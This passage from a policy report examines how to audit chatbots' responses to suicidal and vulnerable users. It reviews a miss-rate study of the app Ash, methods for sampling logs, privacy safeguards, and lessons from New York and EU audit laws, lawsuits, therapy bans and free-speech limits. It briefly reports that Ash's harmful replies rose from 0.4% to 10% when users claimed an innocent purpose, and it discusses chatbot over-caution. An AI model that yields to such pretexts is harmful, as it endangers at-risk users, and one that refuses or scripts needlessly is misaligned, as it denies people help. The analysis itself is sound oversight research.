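| Of those, the scanning software had also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Left for the psychologists to read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

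All three misses involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and the researchers regard them as edge cases. One user mentioned self-harm only by an abbreviation in the last message. Another promised Ash that they would contact someone but didn't get a helpline number. The third felt better after the conversation and left a grateful comment. The researchers count this last conversation as a failure, but under their criteria a cold or clumsy reply would count as a success if it included a crisis line.

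The 0.38% miss rate has several weaknesses besides the choice of denominator discussed earlier. The psychologists did not read the 456 conversations that both the grader and the scanning software flagged, and the study counts all of them as successes. The December result isn't comparable with September's because the stricter rule sent fewer doubtful cases to the psychologists. The grader was also instructed not to flag most users who mentioned passing thoughts of death but denied any intention to act, though some of them may have been hiding how much danger they were in.

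Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that 0.38% is a lower bound. But they report a miss rate for suicide risk of "0/20,000" even though clinicians read fewer than 1,000 of those conversations. The separate random sample of 600 is the best check on the rest, but it included only six people at risk.

The researchers also contrast these results with much higher failure rates on published tests, which they give as 0.4% to 11.27% for suicide and self-harm. The comparison is misleading. Ash gave direct answers to McBain's questions 11.27% of the time, but some of those questions are harmless. It gave harmful replies to a set of dangerous requests 0.4% of the time, and that rate rose to 10% when the user claimed an innocent purpose. Most of the 20,000 real conversations contained no danger. Ash also ran without its scanning software in the tests, and it was almost perfect on two other published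 tests.

A review of real conversations can still find cases that no test writer would think of. One user had given Ash a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the scanning software missed it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth, at New York University, received research funding from it. According to the paper, the funders had no role in the analysis, but the four employees did. The method is worth copying, but an external audit would need someone else to choose the sample and set the rules for flagging.

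### The conversations nobody flagged

A hint that is too vague for the safety software may also be too vague for the chatbot, so misses are likely to be most common in the conversations that the software did not flag. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations involve danger:

| | Conversations with danger | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Software did not flag | 200 | 80 | 40% |
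| All | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |

An operator that reads only flagged conversations would, in good faith, report a miss rate of 2% when the real rate is almost five times as high.

A random sample of the unflagged conversations can correct this. Suppose the software also raised 1,200 false alarms, leaving 98,000 conversations unflagged. If clinicians read 3,000 of these and find two misses, each miss represents about 33 in the full set, so the estimate is about 65 misses. Because the estimate rests on only two misses, the true number could plausibly be from 8 to 236. Reading the sample would take 500 hours at ten minutes per conversation.

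Clinicians would find more misses if a second, more sensitive search first picked out 5,000 suspicious conversations. If those contained 60 of the 80 misses, reading 1,000 of them would turn up about 12. The clinicians could then read a random 2,000 of the other 93,000. If they found no misses there, the rule of three would still allow for as many as 140 in that group. The targeted search can quickly prove that a problem exists, but only the random sample can put an upper limit on the number of undiscovered misses.

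An audit of a general assistant would need an even larger sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Reading logs without exposing people

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, which are private. The company has looked at whether public collections of chats could be used instead. These would help with common medical questions, but people who know that strangers may read their messages probably disclose less about abuse or suicide.

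The simplest safeguard is the on-site reading suggested earlier, which California lets operators require. But auditors who aren't allowed to take notes can't properly support their findings, so the agreement should let them take away counts and descriptions that don't identify anyone.

Using only conversations from users who consent respects their wishes but can bias the sample. Slingshot's researchers used only conversations from people who had opted in, and OpenAI's forecasts leave out users who don't let it use their data to improve its models. Someone hiding an abusive relationship or a suicide attempt may be especially likely to refuse. The operator could at least report how often its safety software flags users who consented and users who refused, which would show whether those who consented are unusual.

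Removing names and phone numbers is easy, but a story can identify someone without them. A widow who describes the accident that killed her husband may be recognisable to anyone who reads the local news. Removing too much is also a problem, because the auditor can't mark a referral without knowing the user's country. Replacing details works better than deleting them. For example, a woman in Manchester could become a woman in Leeds, and the same emergency number would still be correct.

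Auditors could also write a query or an automated grader and watch the operator run it on the logs. They would receive only totals. This protects privacy best, but the totals would contain all the grader's errors. To check that the operator had searched everything, the auditors could hide a few hundred invented conversations in the logs and see whether the totals included them.

A combination would probably work best. The operator could run the auditor's query on all its logs, and clinicians could then read a few hundred conversations on site, with identifying details replaced. They should agree in advance what to do if they come across someone who may still be in danger.

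None of this works if the operator has deleted the conversations. The enacted text of Adam's Law, reproduced by GovBuddy, requires an operator to keep a child's conversations about self-harm for at least three years, but only if the operator has warned a parent of an imminent threat or knows that the child died or was seriously hurt because of the conversations. If nobody noticed the danger, the operator may delete the record before the next audit. Requiring operators to keep a small random sample of all conversations until that audit would fix this, though it would somewhat reduce privacy.

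### Incident reports and mystery users

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that neither the operator nor the auditor expected. From July 2027, California operators that admit children must give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents. The Attorney General must open a separate complaint channel by 2028. The law doesn't require operators to publish the reports they receive or pass them to their auditor. Medical device makers, by contrast, must report serious incidents to the regulator.

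Auditors can't tell from reports how common a failure is, because the number of reports depends partly on publicity and many victims never report anything. In April 2025, users complained quickly because the flattery was obvious. But a man who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may blame the illness when he gets worse, and if he dies, his family may never see the conversation. A chatbot with few reports may therefore still be unsafe. Auditors should investigate each serious report and turn it into a new test conversation to find out how often the failure happens.

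Mystery users are testers who open ordinary accounts and pose as members of the public. They can repeat the same conversations over time to measure change, which incident reports can't do. But they find only the failures their conversations were designed to find, and a new account lacks the months of past conversations that a real user may have. Operators also test updates on small groups of users, so a dozen test accounts might all have the old version while thousands of people have a worse one.

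The timing of tests matters as much as the number of conversations. The bad GPT-4o update was in general use for only about four days, so a test on one day each month would probably have missed it. Testing ten conversations a day would take no more work than testing all 300 on one day. If the failure rate jumped from 1% to 30%, ten conversations would have an 85% chance of producing at least two failures that day, compared with less than 1% at the usual rate.

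## Whether audit duties work, and the alternatives

California's child safety audits aren't due until 2029, so nobody can yet measure whether they protect children. The nearest evidence comes from two older laws, New York City's rules on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act. Neither gives much reason to think that an audit duty by itself makes a product safer.

### New York City's hiring software law

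Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers in New York City to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios", which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

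*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for these audits in the autumn of 2023. In it, 155 Cornell University students checked the websites of 391 employers, with up to 30 minutes for each, to see what a determined job seeker could find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The researchers couldn't show that any of the other 373 employers had broken the law. The law covers software only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one of them be covered, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. A missing report may mean that the employer uses no such software, thinks its software is exempt, is still waiting for an auditor, or has an audit it doesn't want to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance".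 Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using the software for New York jobs.

The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many products on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer posted a report with two low ratios and later removed it without explanation. Employers have a motive to withhold bad results because the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

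In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

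The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than answer complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to search for violators or to investigate all 17 possible violations. It may do better now, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

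Some of these problems would be smaller with chatbots. Few operators of companion chatbots take in more than $500 million a year, so California's Attorney General can list them and see which haven't sent an audit summary. But the rule on updates has the same weakness as New York's law, because whether an early audit is due depends on the operator's own unpublished risk assessment. If an operator releases a new model without an audit, outsiders can't tell whether the operator broke the law or found no increase in risk.

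Auditing a chatbot's answers is also much harder than auditing hiring software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules on hiring software gave auditors a simple ratio to calculate, but still left them to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Someone auditing a chatbot's replies to suicidal users would have far more to decide.

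### What the European audits have shown

The largest online platforms published their first audits under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that each auditor had to judge, with a "reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform met its duties. Accountants use that phrase to mean high confidence, but not certainty.

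The first reports generally found that platforms met most of their duties and breached some. Under the European Commission's rules, a negative finding on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that made one paperwork mistake can get the same overall opinion as one that neglected children's safety. To tell such cases apart, readers have to check the findings on each duty.

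Platforms are also difficult to compare because the rules give auditors considerable freedom to choose their tests. The accounting firm EY audited at least nine of the services, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, while KPMG audited TikTok. The two firms may base a positive finding on different evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines the reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, argues for testing how the platforms' algorithms behave. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) is about sampling the content on a platform and judging it against the law. Both proposals would move these audits closer to a response audit.

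It is hard to credit the audits with particular changes, because the Commission was running its own investigations at the same time. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened a case that month. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August promised never to bring it back, before any platform had published an audit. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. It had announced its preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, also before the first audits were published.

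The TikTok case is encouraging for supporters of checks before release, because a regulator enforced a duty to assess risks before launch and TikTok withdrew a product as a result. But the regulator had to notice the launch and act within weeks, and a yearly audit would have been too slow. Europe's experience applies to ChatGPT more directly than New York's does, because the same European law now covers ChatGPT. It is a much weaker guide to small companion apps, which the law's audits don't cover.

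### Seals of approval

An audit can also do harm by making an unsafe product look safe. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu called this "audit washing". A parent who reads that a chatbot passed an independent child safety audit may reasonably assume that somebody read its answers about self-harm, although a controls audit may have covered only the company's documents. The parent would then supervise the child less than if there had been no audit.

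Supporters of audits reply that publication and penalties prevent this. They argue that if everyone can read a bad report and the operator is penalised for ignoring it, failing an audit has consequences and passing one is meaningful. New York's law had weak versions of both measures. It penalised employers for not publishing but not for a bad result, and it had no central register that would have revealed missing reports. The European law is stronger, since the Commission receives every audit and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but a platform may still decline to follow its auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons.

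The best evidence that the design of an audit matters comes from pollution audits. *Null Compliance* cites a field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in Gujarat, India, where factories had to pay for yearly audits of their emissions. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited then cut pollution.

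This is stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits, because the researchers randomly chose which factories got the new system. It supports the levy on operators described earlier. The rechecking is harder to copy. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions, and a second team can likewise rerun and regrade a sample of test conversations, but there is no obvious way to recheck an auditor's opinion that an operator's controls were adequate. This is another reason to include a response audit.

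### Which users the alternatives would protect

The main alternatives protect different people. The table takes three users and asks whether each measure would reach them:

| Measure | A suicidal 15-year-old using a general assistant | A 40-year-old asking one about chest pain | An adult using an app sold as therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |
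| Ban on AI therapy | No | No | Yes |
| Approval as a medical device | No, without a medical purpose | No, without a medical purpose | Yes |
| Excluding minors | Yes, if age checks work | No | No |
| Voluntary tests | If the operator runs them | If the operator runs them | If the operator runs them |
| California's audit | Yes, for large operators that admit minors | No | No |

Medical device approval demands the most evidence, but it depends on the maker's stated purpose, so it misses the products most people use.

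### Lawsuits

People who favour liability argue that a court can look at what a chatbot wrote to a particular person and compensate the family, without anyone defining a good answer in advance. Lawyers can also force a company to hand over internal records that few auditors would see. The threat of damages applies to every release, including small updates that no auditor would check.

California has made such suits easier. SB 243 lets people sue operators that break its rules, and Adam's Law lets children who suffer actual harm sue. Of the session's AI and privacy laws reviewed in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), private individuals can enforce only Adam's Law. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that the parties to the Raine suit still dispute more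 than a year after it began.

That delay is the obvious weakness of lawsuits, because a judgment in 2028 about a model from 2024 gives operators only vague guidance on what to release next. Liability also depends on victims knowing that the chatbot harmed them, and some never find out. Lawsuits work better for a few serious, well-documented failures than for many small errors. They can coexist with audits, as long as a favourable audit doesn't protect the operator from being sued.

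### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois has forbidden AI therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Supporters of such bans think that someone seeking therapy is entitled to a trained person who can lose their licence. Joy Alafia, who heads California's association of marriage and family therapists, said in a statement released by Senator Padilla's office that AI can fail to recognise emotional cues and make psychotic episodes worse. A ban is also attractive for a practical reason, because nobody has to decide how many bad answers are acceptable.

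Padilla's SB 903 would have brought a similar law to California. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) forbids advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist. Psychotherapy providers could not let AI make treatment decisions without a licensed professional's approval. AI would also need that approval to talk to patients therapeutically, unless the FDA had cleared it for that purpose. Therapists', psychologists' and health workers' organisations sponsored the bill. Its opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis, included TechNet, CalChamber and the state's hospital and medical associations.

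SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. He did sign AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). AB 1979 stops healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform clinical work that requires a licence (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

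SB 903 would have changed little for most people who use chatbots in sensitive domains. It defined psychotherapy as the diagnosis or treatment of a disorder and left out general wellness guidance. A widower who talks to a general assistant every night probably wouldn't have noticed a difference. A company could also have kept selling much the same product if it stopped calling it therapy. Bans are useful against false claims, but they don't improve the answers of chatbots that make no such claims.

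### Keeping children out

Some child safety advocates would keep children away from risky chatbots altogether. They argue that children are easier to manipulate and that no amount of testing can prove a chatbot safe for them. The vetoed AB 1064 came close to this for companion chatbots. In StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media said the bill could have saved children's lives and blamed pressure from the technology industry for the veto.

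Excluding minors is feasible for at least some products. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. But teenagers can lie about their age or move to an app without age checks, and one who can't tell their parents about abuse at home may lose a source of help. Exclusion also doesn't protect adults. It makes the most sense for chatbots that play romantic partners, which have little benefit for children. For a general assistant that a 15-year-old uses for homework, tested safeguards seem better than a ban they will probably get around.

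### Voluntary tests

AI companies tend to favour testing their own products. WilmerHale recounts that leading executives met President Trump in Washington in late September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that relies on self-regulation. The case for self-testing is that a company can test a model months before any outsider sees it and change its tests as soon as a new failure appears. If it publishes the results, customers can choose the safer product.

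Companies run such tests, and OpenAI's have led to improvements. But companies choose what to publish, and Kaur found that safety documents rarely give enough figures to calculate a failure rate. New York's experience suggests that companies would often keep bad results private even if a law required them to publish.

Independent testers could publish results without the companies' agreement. A group funded by American insurers buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings. Such a group could easily afford a suicide-risk test that costs a few hundred dollars per chatbot. Independent testing would give users most of what they want from published results, but the results would come only after release, and the testers would lack the internal access needed to explain failures.

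### People with no other help

All these measures, including audits, can also harm people by delaying a good chatbot or making it too cautious. Some evidence supports this argument, though critics of regulation often make it loosely. In 2023 Han Li and colleagues combined 15 randomised trials of mental health chatbots and found that depression and distress fell more among users than in the comparison groups. Most of those chatbots were much simpler than today's.

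The best-known trial of a newer kind of therapy chatbot tested Therabot, from Dartmouth College. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest were on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among users and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list.

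The FDA's advisers doubted that a waiting list makes a good comparison, because people may improve just from getting attention. But it is the relevant comparison for someone who can't afford a therapist and would otherwise get no treatment. The trial is still limited evidence about general assistants, because Dartmouth's researchers built Therabot for treatment over several years, excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and had staff watch the conversations and step in when something went wrong. A product like that could probably pass a well-designed audit. These results are evidence against a blanket ban on therapy chatbots, and weaker evidence against testing them.

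Delaying a better model does harm that can be estimated. Suppose a new model would cut the miss rate from 4% to 3% among the 1.2 million people who, by OpenAI's figure, express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT each week. If each has one conversation, every week of delay would lead to 12,000 more misses, or 72,000 over a six-week audit. If the new model instead raised the rate from 4% to 5%, releasing it would cause 12,000 extra misses a week until someone noticed. The value of waiting therefore depends on how often new versions are worse and how quickly a test can detect it. A two-day test is easy to justify before any release. When an update already looks safer, operators should be able to release it while a two-month audit continues, because holding it back that long is hard to justify.

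Over-caution is harder to measure, because nobody records the conversations that frightened users abandon after a chatbot gives them a crisis script for the third time. SB 903 included an acknowledgment that AI could expand the capacity of mental health care. Any audit that ignores over-caution will tend to waste that capacity.

### Free speech

In the United States, an audit law also has to survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show that it might not. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court considered a requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act that online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because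 it forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects and pressed them to act as censors. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and misinformation.

California replaced the Design Code Act in September 2026 with a similar but stricter law, according to WilmerHale. Adam's Law has a comparable weakness, because it requires operators to assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children, and that harm would come largely from words. A company challenging the law would certainly cite *NetChoice*, and the state could answer that it is regulating a product's behaviour. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, in a Florida suit against Character.AI over another teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early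 stage that it is.

Judges are more tolerant of laws that make a company disclose plain facts about its own product. It is a plain fact that a chatbot gave a working crisis number in 291 of 300 test conversations, whereas a statement that it adequately protects children's emotional well-being is closer to an opinion. An audit law would therefore be easier to defend in court if the audits used narrow questions, which also help graders agree.

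A law that blocks a release because of the chatbot's answers is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech before anyone hears it. Enforcing accuracy also raises free speech concerns, because the regulator has to decide what is true. This is a much bigger problem for advice on how to grieve than for a maximum safe dose. A legislature that wants its law to last would require a passing score only on acute dangers with settled guidance.

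### Federal preemption

Congress could also override, or preempt, state audit laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposal for federal legislation to displace them, which the order said should spare state laws on child safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, which has opposed every such move since, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. EPIC is right that an executive order can't do so on its own, but an agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the power.

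The most detailed plan in Congress is a draft House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4, 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

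Much would depend on what counts as a law on AI development. Illinois's SB 315, which regulates the developers of frontier models, looks like one. Adam's Law is less likely to count as one because it mostly concerns what operators offer to children. But a company could argue that requiring an audit before release also regulates development. The states' laws stand for now. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow.
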